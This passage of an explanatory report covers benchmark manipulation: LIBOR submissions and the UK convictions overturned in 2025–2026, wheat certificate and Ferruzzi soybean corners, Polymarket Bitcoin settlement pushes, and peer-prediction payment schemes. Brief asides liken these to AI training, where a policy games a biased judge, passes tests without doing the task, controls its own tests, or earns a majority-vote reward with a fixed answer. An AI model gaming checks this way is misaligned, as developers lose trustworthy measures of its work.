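When banks hold opposite positions, distortions of this kind can partly cancel, as they do in Zhang's model of spot traders. But the panel's answers weren't independent. Traders at different banks sometimes colluded. Submitters also relied on brokers for market news, and some brokers were willing to help a trader who paid them large commissions. A broker who suggested the same slanted figure to several banks could bias their submissions in the same direction, to that trader's benefit.

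### A small market under a very large one

*Benchmark Competition* (Guan, 2021) reports that contracts tied to US dollar LIBOR covered about $200 trillion in 2016, ten times the annual output of the US economy. That figure is the total on which interest was calculated, not money that changed hands. Guan cites an estimate that even a change of 25 basis points could bring Citigroup $936 million of interest revenue in a single quarter.

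The lending that LIBOR was supposed to measure was tiny by comparison. Duffie and Stein looked at data from a unit of J.P. Morgan that covered 40–45% of the market for unsecured bank borrowing. Between 2011 and early 2014, the data included 25 to 30 three-month transactions on a typical day, worth about $1 billion in total. On the quietest day of 2013 there was one, for $1 million. Lending between banks was only part of this, because the figures include bank borrowing from investors of all kinds. On most days, most banks took no three-month loans from other banks.

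Swaps tied to three-month dollar LIBOR covered about $100 trillion, or 100,000 times as much as that daily borrowing. Duffie and Stein acknowledge that this compares a day's borrowing with a stock of contracts built up over years. Daily trading in the contracts was still about 1,000 times the daily borrowing.

The market for LIBOR contracts grew so large because traders prefer to trade where others already do. LIBOR included the risk that a bank would fail, which suited banks that wanted to hedge their own borrowing costs. Most people who traded swaps only wanted to hedge or bet on interest rates in general, and a rate without that risk would have served them as well. But LIBOR contracts were the cheapest and easiest to trade, and no one gained by being the only one to switch. As the number of contracts grew, the benchmark became more attractive to traders and more profitable to distort.

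### From opinions to transactions

Duffie and Stein each helped lead a group that advised regulators on reform. The groups recommended basing benchmarks on actual transactions as far as possible and moving most derivatives to a rate from a much larger market.

A prototype called LIBOR+ tested the first idea. If a bank had borrowed that day, the formula used the rate the bank paid. Otherwise, it used the bank's last transaction, with less weight the older it was. The result stayed reasonably close to LIBOR for one-month and three-month loans but varied more from day to day.

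It did worse for six-month loans, partly because there were so few of them. Also, when markets are under stress, only the strongest banks find it worthwhile to borrow for six months, so an average of actual loans leaves out the banks in trouble and comes out too low. A developer who checks a model's answers against ground truth only where checking is easy could end up with a similarly unrepresentative sample.

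Transactions can also be manipulated. Duffie and Stein warn that a trader with large positions could borrow or lend at distorted rates to move LIBOR+. They conclude that no formula could make such a thin market a safe basis for so many contracts.

All LIBOR settings ended in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025), while its euro counterpart, EURIBOR, continues. SOFR replaced LIBOR for the dollar and SONIA replaced it for sterling, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *UK Supreme Court allows appeals against LIBOR and EURIBOR trader manipulation convictions*. SOFR is calculated from overnight loans backed by US Treasury securities. By late 2024 these loans totaled more than $2 trillion a day, about 2,000 times the three-month borrowing in Duffie and Stein's data.

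SOFR is far harder to manipulate than LIBOR, but it reflects almost none of the risk that a bank will fail, because it is based on loans backed by Treasury securities. During the crisis of 2007–2009, LIBOR rose by several percentage points while Treasury rates fell. A bank that had made loans at a rate tied to Treasuries would have earned less just as its own borrowing became more expensive. Developers face a similar trade-off when they replace a judge's opinion of a whole solution with an exact check of its last line.

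### What the juries were told

British prosecutors charged 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR between 2013 and 2019. Juries acquitted 11 and convicted seven, and two pleaded guilty. The best-known defendant was Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and Citigroup. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years, which an appeal court reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, received a four-year sentence in 2019 for trying to influence EURIBOR.

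Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trades, but argued that he only wanted them to choose among figures they could honestly have given. The judge told the jury that if a submitter took any account of a trader's interests, the answer was not genuine or honest as a matter of law, even if the submitter would have entered the same figure anyway.

The Supreme Court unanimously held in July 2025 that this was wrong. Leggatt reasoned that a LIBOR answer was an opinion, and an opinion is false only if the person who gives it doesn't hold it. Whether they hold it is a question of fact for a jury. An interest in the result gives someone a motive to lie, but doesn't prove that they lied. Leggatt imagines a submitter who arrives at a best estimate of 2.53%, considers what would suit the bank's trades, and still enters 2.53%. It is hard to see what is false about that answer.

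Because Hayes had admitted asking for helpful figures, the judge's instruction settled the question of falsity against him and left the jury to decide only whether he had been dishonest. The judge's instructions at Palombo's trial were less extreme but contained the same basic error.

The court overturned the convictions because the juries had not been free to decide whether the submitters' answers were genuine. It did not find that either trader was innocent. Leggatt wrote that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted them, and he agreed that LIBOR's definition did not allow a bank to consider its own trading advantage.

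On October 7, 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which had sent the cases back to the court, found nothing to distinguish them from those of Hayes and Palombo (*Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed*, 2026). Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. Bittar argued that he had done so on the wrong legal basis, as Harris-Davison (2026) reported in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*. The court said it would give its reasons later. All seven jury convictions have now been quashed, along with one of the two that followed guilty pleas.

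### A range of honest answers

These cases were hard to prosecute partly because the LIBOR question rarely had a single right answer. Hayes told investigators that a bank might be able to borrow at any of five neighboring rates in one morning. He said he almost never asked for a particular figure, only for a high or a low one. Leggatt accepted that a submitter could honestly believe the rate lay between 2.50% and 2.53% and have no reason to prefer any figure in that range.

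Courts have disagreed about what a prosecutor must prove. In 2022 a US appeals court reversed the convictions of Connolly and a colleague because prosecutors hadn't shown that Deutsche Bank was unable to borrow at the rates it submitted. Leggatt points out that a submission that was too high could never be false under this test, since a bank can always find someone willing to lend to it at more than the market rate. Under English law, the test is instead whether the submitter believed the figure. A prosecutor can prove that they didn't, but needs evidence of what they were thinking, such as the emails at Deutsche Bank.

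Manipulation is hard to detect from the submitted rates alone. Suppose a submitter thinks 2.50%, 2.51%, 2.52% and 2.53% are equally likely to be correct, and always enters whichever suits a trader. On a day when the trader wants a high rate, the submitter enters 2.53%, which is 1.5 basis points above the middle of the range, but no one can show that it is wrong.

A pattern would emerge over time. A submitter who ignored the trader would still enter the most helpful of the four figures on about 25 days out of 100, so entering it on 90 days would strongly suggest that the submitter was favoring the trader. But to see this, an investigator would have to know the submitter's honest range on each day and which way the trader stood to gain, and only people inside the bank knew both.

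Scores from a judge can hide bias in the same way. If 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 are all reasonable scores for an essay, a judge can give 8 when the writing sounds confident and 6 when it sounds cautious, and nobody can prove any single score wrong. To find the bias, a developer would have to suspect that confidence affected the scores and compare many of them. Meanwhile, training would gradually make the policy's essays more confident. If a judge accepts 31 for a sum whose answer is 41, however, a developer can find the error by checking one reference answer.

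The people who designed EURIBOR knew that banks had interests of their own. Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of its code of conduct, said in a witness statement for the defense that a bank could choose between two equally correct rates for commercial reasons. He and his colleagues expected the subjective views of 64 banks to produce "a balanced, objective reference rate." This is reasonable if the banks' interests differ and they answer independently. But banks that lowballed shared an interest in reporting low rates, and collusion and brokers kept banks from answering independently.

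### A certificate worth more than its wheat

Between 2005 and 2010, some Chicago grain futures expired as much as 35% above the spot price, even though they were settled by delivery. Delivery is supposed to prevent this kind of drift, because a buyer who receives real wheat doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its price. Adjemian and colleagues traced the gap to the delivery certificate, which its holder could exchange for grain at any time or keep by paying a storage fee that the exchange set.

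The trouble began when the market rent for storage rose above the fee that certificate holders paid. Suppose space for a bushel of wheat rents for 11 cents a month, but a certificate holder pays only 5 cents. Someone who wants to own wheat saves 6 cents a month by holding the certificate instead of the grain. If traders expect this to continue for ten months, they will pay about 60 cents more for a certificate than for a bushel. With wheat at $6.00, the futures contract expires at about $6.60.

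The grain merchant described earlier would buy wheat at $6.00 and deliver it for $6.60. But only the operators of approved warehouses can issue certificates. An operator who issues one makes 60 cents at once, but then earns 5 cents a month storing the wheat in space that could earn 11. That 6-cent monthly shortfall uses up the 60 cents in ten months. Buyers had no reason to close the gap either, since exchanging a $6.60 certificate for its wheat would have left them with $6.00 worth of grain.

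Farmers who had used the contract as a hedge could lose money. Suppose a farmer sold one contract for 5,000 bushels at $6.00 a bushel in the spring. If wheat still sells for $6.00 in December but the contract trades at $6.60, the farmer loses $3,000 closing it out. The harvest brings in only what the farmer expected, so it doesn't offset the loss.

The exchange repaired the wheat contract in 2010 by letting the storage fee change with the difference in price between one contract and the next. Traders won't pay much more for the later contract than it would cost to buy a certificate now and hold it until then, so storage and interest together limit the difference. If the difference stays close to that limit, storage is probably scarce and the fee too low. When it averages more than 80% of the limit over a set period, the fee rises by a tenth of a cent per bushel per day, or about 3 cents a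 month. When it averages less than 50%, the fee falls by the same amount, though not below a minimum.

In the example, two increases would take the fee from 5 cents to 11. The certificate would then offer no saving, and its price would fall back to the price of the wheat. The exchange didn't need to know the market price of storage, because it could tell from traders' prices when the fee was too low.

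The wheat contract converged better after the change, but the new fee may not explain all of the improvement. The exchange had added delivery locations for wheat a year earlier, and corn and soybean futures also started converging again even though their storage fees stayed fixed.

This failure occurred because the exchange had tied the contract to something that usually had the same value as wheat, and then the two values diverged. No one had to manipulate anything. An exact check can fail in a similar way, as when a program passes all its tests without doing what the user wanted.

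### Ferruzzi's soybeans

In the other kind of failure, the delivered goods are real but one trader controls them. Ferruzzi, an Italian conglomerate, was a major trader and processor of soybeans. At the start of May 1989 it held futures on about 20 million bushels in Chicago. Regulators had exempted it from the position limit for speculators because it said it needed the contracts for its business.

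According to Pirrong's reconstruction in *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets*, about 9 million bushels changed hands through delivery that month, and Ferruzzi reportedly took a large share. It must also have sold contracts on at least 11 million bushels. A corner needs both, because taking delivery pushes up the price and selling contracts turns the higher price into profit.

Ferruzzi maintained that it needed the soybeans. Pirrong compared their cost with that of the alternatives. On May 8, the Chicago futures price was 16 cents a bushel below the price at the Gulf of Mexico, the main export point. Getting beans from a Chicago warehouse to the Gulf cost 21.5 cents for the barge, 6 cents for loading, 6 cents for the difference in grade, and about 3 cents for other expenses. Ferruzzi shipped its Chicago beans to the Gulf even though they cost 20.5 cents a bushel more than beans already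 there.

Soybeans also moved in odd ways. They normally leave Chicago by barge down the Illinois River. That spring, warehouse operators brought barges of beans up the river to Chicago, unloaded them for delivery, and loaded others for the trip back down at almost the same time. One merchant sent a shipload of soybeans west across the Great Lakes to Chicago, and shortly afterwards Ferruzzi sent another shipload east to Canada.

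By the start of July, Ferruzzi owned about 85% of the soybeans available for delivery and held more than 20 million bushels of July futures. According to Pirrong's survey of manipulation, this futures position was five times the deliverable supply, and Ferruzzi had built it with less than 1% of the trading in the July contract. After the close on July 11, the CFTC withdrew the exemption, and the exchange ordered all large traders to reduce their positions over the remaining days.

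The July price by itself was only weak evidence of a corner, because soybean prices in general were falling and a corner could be under way without any obvious rise. Pirrong estimated how July futures normally moved with later contracts, soybean oil and meal, and soybeans in central Illinois. He then looked for days when the July price departed from that pattern.

On July 12, after the order, the July price fell 1.75% more than expected from the other prices. It rose 3.16% more than expected on July 18 and 19, when traders feared that Ferruzzi would defy the exchange. On July 20, after Ferruzzi had sold almost all of its position, the price fell 6.38% more than expected, the largest such drop in 14 years of data. Pirrong estimates that the July price had been at least 5% too high.

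The main competing explanation was the weather. A drought in 1988 had left stocks low, and traders feared another. Pirrong replies that a drought would raise soybean prices across the country, so it would not explain why prices in Chicago rose relative to those in central Illinois, or why the gap suddenly closed when one company sold its contracts.

Many farmers saw the exchange's order as the real interference and blamed it for lower prices across the Midwest. Ferruzzi admitted no wrongdoing, but it accepted the largest fine the exchange had ever imposed and paid $21.5 million to settle a class action.

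Delivery still kept the futures price close to the price of soybeans in Chicago. But traders around the world used the contract to hedge soybeans grown elsewhere, and the Chicago price no longer reflected their value. Sellers could also deliver in Toledo, and Pirrong's theorem about delivery options, described among the economic models, suggests that more such locations would have made the corner harder. In training, a policy with write access to the tests for its own code has comparable control over how that code is checked.

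### How often, and compared with what

Corners and squeezes were common long before Ferruzzi. Pirrong documented 124 of them in the United States between 1867 and 1921, more than two a year. Congress outlawed manipulation of grain futures in 1922. During cotton corners in 1903 and 1909–10, English mills shipped their cotton back across the Atlantic to sell it at the inflated American price. When the corners ended, the same cotton returned to England.

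Case histories are best at providing evidence like this resemblance to the barges of 1989. Theory predicts these wasteful journeys, and their appearance in two different goods 80 years apart makes the account of how corners work more convincing. Histories can also record how a corner fails. In both the Leiter wheat corner of 1898 and BP's corner of the propane market in 2004, the high price attracted more deliveries than the buyer had expected, and the corner lost money.

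A count of 124 doesn't give the chance that any one contract will fail, because we don't know how many contracts expired without trouble or how many corners left no record. It also comes from a period with few legal restraints, so it is probably a poor guide to markets today.

Court records are an even less reliable measure of how common manipulation is. As of 2019, British prosecutors had nine convictions over LIBOR and EURIBOR. At least eight of them no longer stand, although the traders' messages have not changed. Investigators found those messages because traders had put their requests in writing, so any trader who asked a submitter in person would be missing from the record.

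It is also often hard to know what the price or rate would have been without the distortion. We can calculate the effect of Deutsche Bank's answer in November 2005 exactly, because the submitter had written down the original figure and the other banks' answers are on file. For Ferruzzi, Pirrong had to infer the undistorted price from other markets, and the estimate is convincing only if the usual relationship between the markets would have held. With lowballing, every bank on the panel may have been answering too low, so an estimate of the true rate has to come from outside the panel.

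## Before-and-after studies of settlement rules

When an exchange launches a contract or changes how one settles, researchers can compare the same market before and after, instead of relying on other markets as Pirrong did for soybeans. The most detailed study of this kind examines a five-minute bet on the price of Bitcoin.

### A five-minute contract

Polymarket runs a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. Disputes over some contracts, such as those on elections, can go to a vote of token holders, but the company's short Bitcoin contracts settle automatically on a published price. In the five-minute contract, an "Up" share pays $1 if Bitcoin ends at or above its starting price, and a "Down" share pays $1 if it doesn't. An Up price of 40 cents means traders think a rise is about 40% likely. A new contract starts every five minutes, day and night.

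*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) combined Polymarket's trading records with those of Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, which shows the wallet, or account, behind each one. *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) points out that investigators need a normal trading pattern for comparison, which a contract on a one-off event rarely offers. The Bitcoin contract is easier to study in this respect because it ran about 16,000 times in its first eight weeks.

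The settlement price comes from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Several firms each calculate a volume-weighted average across exchanges. Chainlink's operators each take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. Manipulating this price may cost less than moving the price on many exchanges separately, because arbitrageurs keep the exchanges' prices close together and a push on the largest exchange soon reaches the others. Binance's price ended on the same side of the contract's threshold as the official result about 85% of the time, and always did when Bitcoin had moved by more than about 0.13%.

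Manipulating Bitcoin's price to win a bet on Polymarket can be profitable even though much less money is traded on Polymarket, because the manipulator only needs to trade at the end. In a typical five minutes, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Suppose Bitcoin started at $100,000 and stands at $99,970 with ten seconds left. A trader holds 9,000 Up shares, bought at 10 cents each for $900. The trader buys 17 bitcoins for about $1.7 million, which raises the price by $60, and sells them after the price falls back. The trader overpays by an average of $30 per bitcoin, or $510 in all. The shares pay $9,000, which leaves a profit of $7,590 before fees.

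### The last ten seconds

Polymarket introduced its contracts in stages, which allowed Dai and colleagues to compare three periods.

| Period | Contracts trading, of the three studied |
|---|---|
| July 1 – October 8, 2025 | None |
| October 9, 2025 – February 11, 2026 | Fifteen-minute and four-hour |
| February 12 – April 8, 2026 | Fifteen-minute, four-hour and five-minute |

They measured net order flow on Binance, the gap between buying and selling by traders who accept a price already on offer. In the first period, the last ten seconds of each five minutes looked like the rest. Once the five-minute contract was trading, net order flow in those seconds, relative to earlier in the same five minutes, was about 50% higher than in the first period, and price moves were 15% larger. About a tenth of the final move reversed within the next ten seconds, which did not happen in the first period.

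Other things in the crypto market may have changed between October and February, so a comparison within the third period is more convincing. In about 6% of contracts, Up still cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, so a small push to the price could decide the result. The final burst of order flow in these contracts was 3.9 times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed. News is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it wouldn't arrive mainly in the last ten seconds of undecided contracts, and the price changes it causes usually last.

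Market makers, who offer to both buy and sell, behaved as if they expected someone to push the price. At the end of undecided contracts, compared with other contracts, they offered to trade about 64% less near the current price on Polymarket and 19% more on Binance.

### Near-certain bets that lost

To find individual cases, Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same contract. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 contracts, as manipulated. The final flow in these contracts averaged $1.7 million and was at least 16 times the typical flow.

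Half of these pushes ran against the side that Polymarket's traders favored. The table shows how often the other side, the underdog, then won.

| Price of the favored side ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins in normal contracts | Underdog wins when the push backs it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
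| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

In the last row, a side that looked almost certain to win lost 34% of the time when heavy trading went against it. This figure probably overstates the effect of manipulation. Dai and colleagues argue that the comparison isn't mechanical, because they selected contracts by the size of the flow and not its direction. But the 34% covers only contracts in which the flow ran against the favorite, and selling on that scale lowers the price whatever the reason for it. The reversals and the concentration in undecided contracts are better evidence of the traders' intent.

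### Could it have been hedging?

A market maker who has sold many Up shares loses money if Bitcoin rises. It could protect itself by buying Bitcoin, which would raise the price even if the market maker had no intent to manipulate it.

Hedging doesn't explain what happened in the near-certain contracts. When Up costs 3 cents with ten seconds left, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely changes the contract's value, so traders have almost nothing to hedge. Hedging could have added to a push that had already brought Bitcoin's price close to the threshold, but it couldn't have started the push.

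The timing doesn't fit either. In contracts that ended with an upward push, market makers' exposure grew steadily over the five minutes, but net buying on Binance was still about zero after three and a half minutes, and almost all of it came in the last ten seconds.

Dai and colleagues also argue that the market makers had too little at stake for anyone to buy $1.7 million of Bitcoin as protection. As the last ten seconds began, the market makers together had sold about 1,350 more Up shares than they held, so they could lose about $1,400 at most. But in an undecided contract, a textbook hedge can be very large even when the possible loss is small. Suppose Up and Down are equally likely, and a $20 rise in Bitcoin would add 30 cents to an Up share. The market makers would lose $405 on that rise, and they would need about 20 bitcoins, worth $2 million, to offset it. Overpayment and fees would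 use up much of what the hedge protected. Hedging may explain some of the flow in undecided contracts, but it can't explain the upsets in near-certain ones.

### Who gained

To identify likely manipulators, Dai and colleagues looked for wallets that had traded in at least five of the contracts labeled as manipulated and made at least $2,000 on them. They found 821 among about 243,000. These wallets gained $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. On all other contracts, the 821 wallets gained only $90,000.

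Luck could also explain why the wallets had an advantage only where there was a push. If 243,000 people bet against each other on coin tosses every day, and we picked those who won at least $2,000 on Mondays, that group would have large winnings on Mondays and roughly break even on other days. Everyone else, as a group, would have lost money on Mondays. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could catch traders who were lucky or had other information. The $8.2 million is therefore better read as the gains of a suspicious group than as a measurement of what manipulators took.

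Their model, which builds on Kumar and Seppi's, gives a separate reason to expect ordinary traders to lose. Bitcoin dealers in the model see that someone has bought Up and suspect that a late purchase of Bitcoin is meant to push up the price, so they raise the price less than they otherwise would, even when the buying is genuine. In the model's numerical example, an honest trader pays 50 cents for an Up share that, as a result, pays out 47% of the time.

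### A longer contract

A longer contract gives Bitcoin's price more time to move away from where it started, so fewer contracts are still undecided at the end. In the model, pushing the price is worthwhile only if earlier buying and selling have nearly balanced, which becomes rare as the number of orders grows.

The fifteen-minute contract ends at every third five-minute mark, so Dai and colleagues compared those marks with the others to test its effect. They used the second period, before the five-minute contract launched, and adjusted for any difference between the two groups of marks before Polymarket's contracts existed. The fifteen-minute contract raised net order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7% and had no detectable effect on price moves or reversals.

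The model doesn't fully explain this result. Even among the 229 fifteen-minute contracts that were nearly even with ten seconds left, the final burst was only about 27% larger than in the others. A push could have decided these contracts, so their rarity can't explain why so few people tried.

Perhaps traders hadn't yet learned how to do it. In the third period, a fifteen-minute contract was sometimes nearly even when the five-minute contract ending at the same moment was not. In those cases, the final burst was about three times as large as when neither contract was nearly even, and more of the price move reversed. That estimate is based on only 132 cases, but it suggests that a fifteen-minute contract is less safe than it appeared in the earlier months.

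### An average over the last minute

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On August 7, Polymarket switched from settling on a single price to settling on an average over time. Since August 14, the five-minute contract has used a 60-second average for both its starting and final prices. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before August 7 with the 79 days from August 14.

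| Measure | 79 days before | 79 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in net order flow in the last ten seconds, compared with summer 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Final burst in undecided contracts, compared with others | 3.3 times as large | No clear difference |
| Near-certain side loses when a push runs against it | 27% | 2.5% |
| Near-certain side loses in normal contracts | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gains of 921 flagged wallets on contracts with a push | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

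The last row is the most dramatic but the weakest evidence. Dai and colleagues chose the 921 wallets for their gains before the switch, so the wallets would be expected to gain much less afterward even if the rule had stayed the same. Only 323 of them were still trading after the switch. A better test would choose the wallets using half of the days before the switch and measure their earlier gains on the other half.

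Dai and colleagues applied the selection rule again after the switch, which gives a rough idea of the gains it produces by itself. They used the tenth of contracts with the heaviest one-sided trading over the whole last minute. The rule picked 184 wallets that gained $1.1 million on those contracts but won just as often on the other contracts. Selection can therefore produce sizable gains without other signs of manipulation. It probably didn't produce all of the $7.4 million, although trading per contract had also fallen by more than a third.

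The evidence from order flow doesn't depend on which wallets Dai and colleagues chose. After the switch, the extra burst in undecided contracts disappeared, as did the extra reversal that followed it. Near-certain sides also stopped losing unusually often, though for these contracts they measured certainty 60 seconds before the end, compared with ten seconds for the earlier ones.

Averaging makes a late push much less effective. In the earlier example, lifting the price by $60 for ten seconds would raise a 60-second average by only $10, which isn't enough to win. To raise the average by $60 in the last ten seconds, the trader would have to buy 102 bitcoins and overpay by $18,360, more than the shares are worth. But spreading the purchases is cheaper, as in the calculation with six windows. Buying 17 bitcoins in each ten-second interval would mean overpaying by $3,060 and still leave a profit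 of $5,040.

Dai and colleagues looked for this kind of spreading and found little of it. Order flow rose slightly in earlier parts of the last minute, but not especially in undecided contracts. Perhaps pushing the price for a whole minute gives other traders too much time to sell into the move. The publicity may also have scared manipulators away, and comparing two 79-day periods can't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the new rule.

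### Corn, volatility and Indian shares

Each day, futures traders pay their losses or receive their gains based on a settlement price. Until June 25, 2012, the Chicago Board of Trade calculated this price for corn from trades made on the exchange floor in the last minute of trading. From then on, it also counted electronic trades. *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close* (Onur and Reiffen, 2018) compares trading in the months before and after the change.

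Before the change, the trading floor handled a little over 10% of corn trading over the whole day, but more than 30% in the last minute. Afterwards, its share of last-minute trading fell below 13%. Live cattle futures, whose settlement rule stayed the same, had no such drop. Relative to cattle, the floor's share of last-minute corn trading fell by 12.5 percentage points.

This doesn't prove manipulation, because a fund that promises clients the settlement price also has reason to trade where the exchange sets it. Onur and Reiffen reply that such funds would have moved their last-minute trades to the electronic market. Instead, total last-minute trading by the 208 most active floor traders fell by nearly 70%. But Onur and Reiffen picked traders who had already been active in the last minute before the rule changed, so some decline was likely anyway, as with the Polymarket wallets.

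The study also checked whether the price moved back by the next morning. It did so 57.3% of the time before the change and 48.7% afterwards. The study reports this difference as statistically significant, but with one observation per day for about 80 trading days in each period, it could easily be chance. The drop in the standard deviation of price changes within the settlement minute, from 5.7 cents to 1.5 cents a bushel, is more convincing. It suggests that the old price depended on too few trades.

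The exchange calculates the VIX settlement from auction prices for options on the S&P 500 share index (Bloomberg View, *VIX manipulation!?*, 2017). In *Manipulation in the VIX?*, Griffin and Shams (2018) compared options that count towards settlement with options that don't. They found that trading volume jumped at settlement only in the options used in the calculation, and jumped more in those with more influence on the result. They also compared the VIX with a similar European contract that has a different settlement procedure.

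BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports that Cboe, the exchange that runs the VIX, said traders were simply replacing expiring VIX futures with options. This could explain why traders bought only the options that make up the index. Griffin and Shams tested hedging and coordinated trading as explanations, partly with the European comparison, and concluded that manipulation fitted the evidence better.

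A case in India shows how manipulators can avoid much of the cost of pushing a price. The country's securities regulator alleged that traders manipulated the settlement price of cash-settled futures on one company's shares in September 2012. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) describes the alleged method as rapid circular trading, in which a group passes the same shares around among its own accounts. Because the group pays any inflated price to itself, it largely avoids the overpayment that limits profits in the simple model. Agarwalla and colleagues built a method to screen trading data for this pattern and found a few suspected cases, but declined to judge whether any was manipulation. Their study doesn't test a change of rule, but it suggests that averaging would offer less protection if a group could keep trading with itself for the whole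 averaging period.

### A push at one moment and a lasting bias

Averaging has the most direct support of the possible remedies, from Polymarket's switch. The corn study supports basing a price on a deeper market, as does the timing of the Polymarket pushes. A given sum moves Bitcoin's price further at weekends, and 44% of the pushes came then, compared with 27% of normal contracts. The evidence for longer contracts is weaker because of what happened to the fifteen-minute contract in the third period.

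These remedies work against someone who only needs the price to be wrong briefly. They do little about a persistent error, such as the lowballing of LIBOR. A month-long average would include the error every day, and a longer contract would still pay out based on the wrong rate.

Some of the main tests in these studies would also miss a lasting bias. Dai and colleagues, like Onur and Reiffen, looked for prices that moved around settlement and then moved back, but a benchmark that is low every day doesn't move back.

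A model judge's preference for confident writing is closer to the LIBOR case. Averaging ten of the judge's scores for an essay would reduce random variation, but all ten would reflect the preference. The scores also wouldn't return to their proper level later, so a developer would need true labels to measure how far off they were.

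## Payment for agreement when no answer can be checked

For some questions, nobody will ever have true labels. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the examples of what a policy caused and whether a post counts as misinformation. For such questions, researchers have designed payments that depend only on how one person's report compares with other people's.

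### Two reviewers and one product

The simplest scheme pays two people if they give the same answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses product reviews to explain what is wrong with it.

A product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of its users a good experience, and a low-quality one gives 45% a good experience. Ana and Ben each try the product and report "good" or "bad" to a website. If Ana has a good experience, she thinks there is a 71% chance that Ben had one too. If she has a bad experience, she still thinks there is a 54% chance that Ben had a good one.

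Suppose the website pays each of them $1 if their reports match. The table shows what Ana can expect to earn if Ben is honest.

| Ana's experience | She reports "good" | She reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 71 cents | 29 cents |
| Bad | 54 cents | 46 cents |

After a bad experience, Ana earns more by lying, so honesty is not an equilibrium (a situation where nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior). Both reporting "good" every time is an equilibrium, and it pays better than honesty. Ana and Ben then always earn $1 each, while two honest reviewers would match only 62.5% of the time. They could also earn $1 each by always reporting "bad." A majority-vote reward has the same property, since a policy that gives the same answer in every sample earns the full reward whether or not the answer is right.

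### Paying for a forecast

Miller and colleagues proposed a different payment, which they called peer prediction. The website uses Ana's report to forecast Ben's, and pays Ana according to how well the forecast turns out. One suitable score is

score = ln(probability that the forecast gave to Ben's actual report)

If Ana reports "good," the website forecasts a 71% chance that Ben will report "good" and a 29% chance that he will report "bad." If she reports "bad," the forecast is 54% and 46%. After a bad experience, Ana's expected scores are

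honest: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

lying: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Ana now earns more by reporting honestly, because a lie would make the forecast too confident that Ben will report "good." The website can add a constant to make the payments positive, or multiply the scores to make careful reviewing worth the effort, and neither change gives Ana a reason to lie.

The method assumes that the reviewers have the same beliefs about products and experiences, and that the website knows those beliefs. It also assumes that, for a product of a given quality, the reviewers' experiences are independent of each other.

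Ana should be honest only if she expects Ben to be. If Ben always reports "good," her best response is to do the same. Her payment is then −0.34 each time, compared with an average of −0.63 when both are honest. Both always reporting "bad" is also an equilibrium, but the payment is then only −0.78.

Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* suggests that one participant known for scrupulous honesty can be enough to make everyone expect the truth. That works here if the website compares every report with that person's. But if it sometimes compares Ana's report with one from someone who always reports "good," it would have to use the honest reviewer about four times in five before Ana would gain by reporting a bad experience.

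When reviewers report in sequence and the website scores each against the next, the last reviewer has nobody to be compared with and so no reason to be honest. The reviewer before is scored against a report that may not be honest, and so has no reason to be honest either, and the same applies to each earlier reviewer, back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest that with ten reviewers, the website could keep the last three reports secret until all three are in. It would then score reviewer 8 against 9, 9 against 10, and 10 against 8.

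### Answers that are more common than predicted

A website often doesn't know what its reviewers believe. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets around this by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

score = ln(share who gave this person's answer ÷ average predicted share) + α × sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(this person's predicted share ÷ actual share)]

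The average is a geometric mean, and α is a positive weight that the operator chooses. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a large group of honest people review a low-quality product from the example above, and 45% report "good" while 55% report "bad." Those who report "good" predict that 71% of the group will do the same, and those who report "bad" predict that 54% will report "good." The average prediction is about 61% for "good" and 37.5% for "bad." "Bad" is more common than predicted, so it earns ln(55 ÷ 37.5), or +0.38, while "good" earns −0.30. If α is 1, prediction errors lower the "bad" group's score by 0.01 and the "good" group's by 0.15.

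A reviewer who had a bad experience can't be sure that the product is low quality. If it is high quality, "bad" will be rarer than predicted and earn a negative score. Taking both possibilities into account, the reviewer can expect about +0.15 from the first part for answering honestly and −0.19 for lying. The method works because people treat their own experience as evidence about other people's, so each expects the rest of the group to underestimate how common that experience is.

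Prelec's method still assumes shared beliefs, though the operator doesn't need to know them, and it needs a large group. If everyone reports "good" and predicts that everyone else will, they all score zero. An honest group scores above zero on average if α is below 1. But if everyone swaps "good" and "bad" in both answers and predictions, they score the same as if they had been honest, and the operator draws the opposite conclusion.

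### A market that pays on its last forecast

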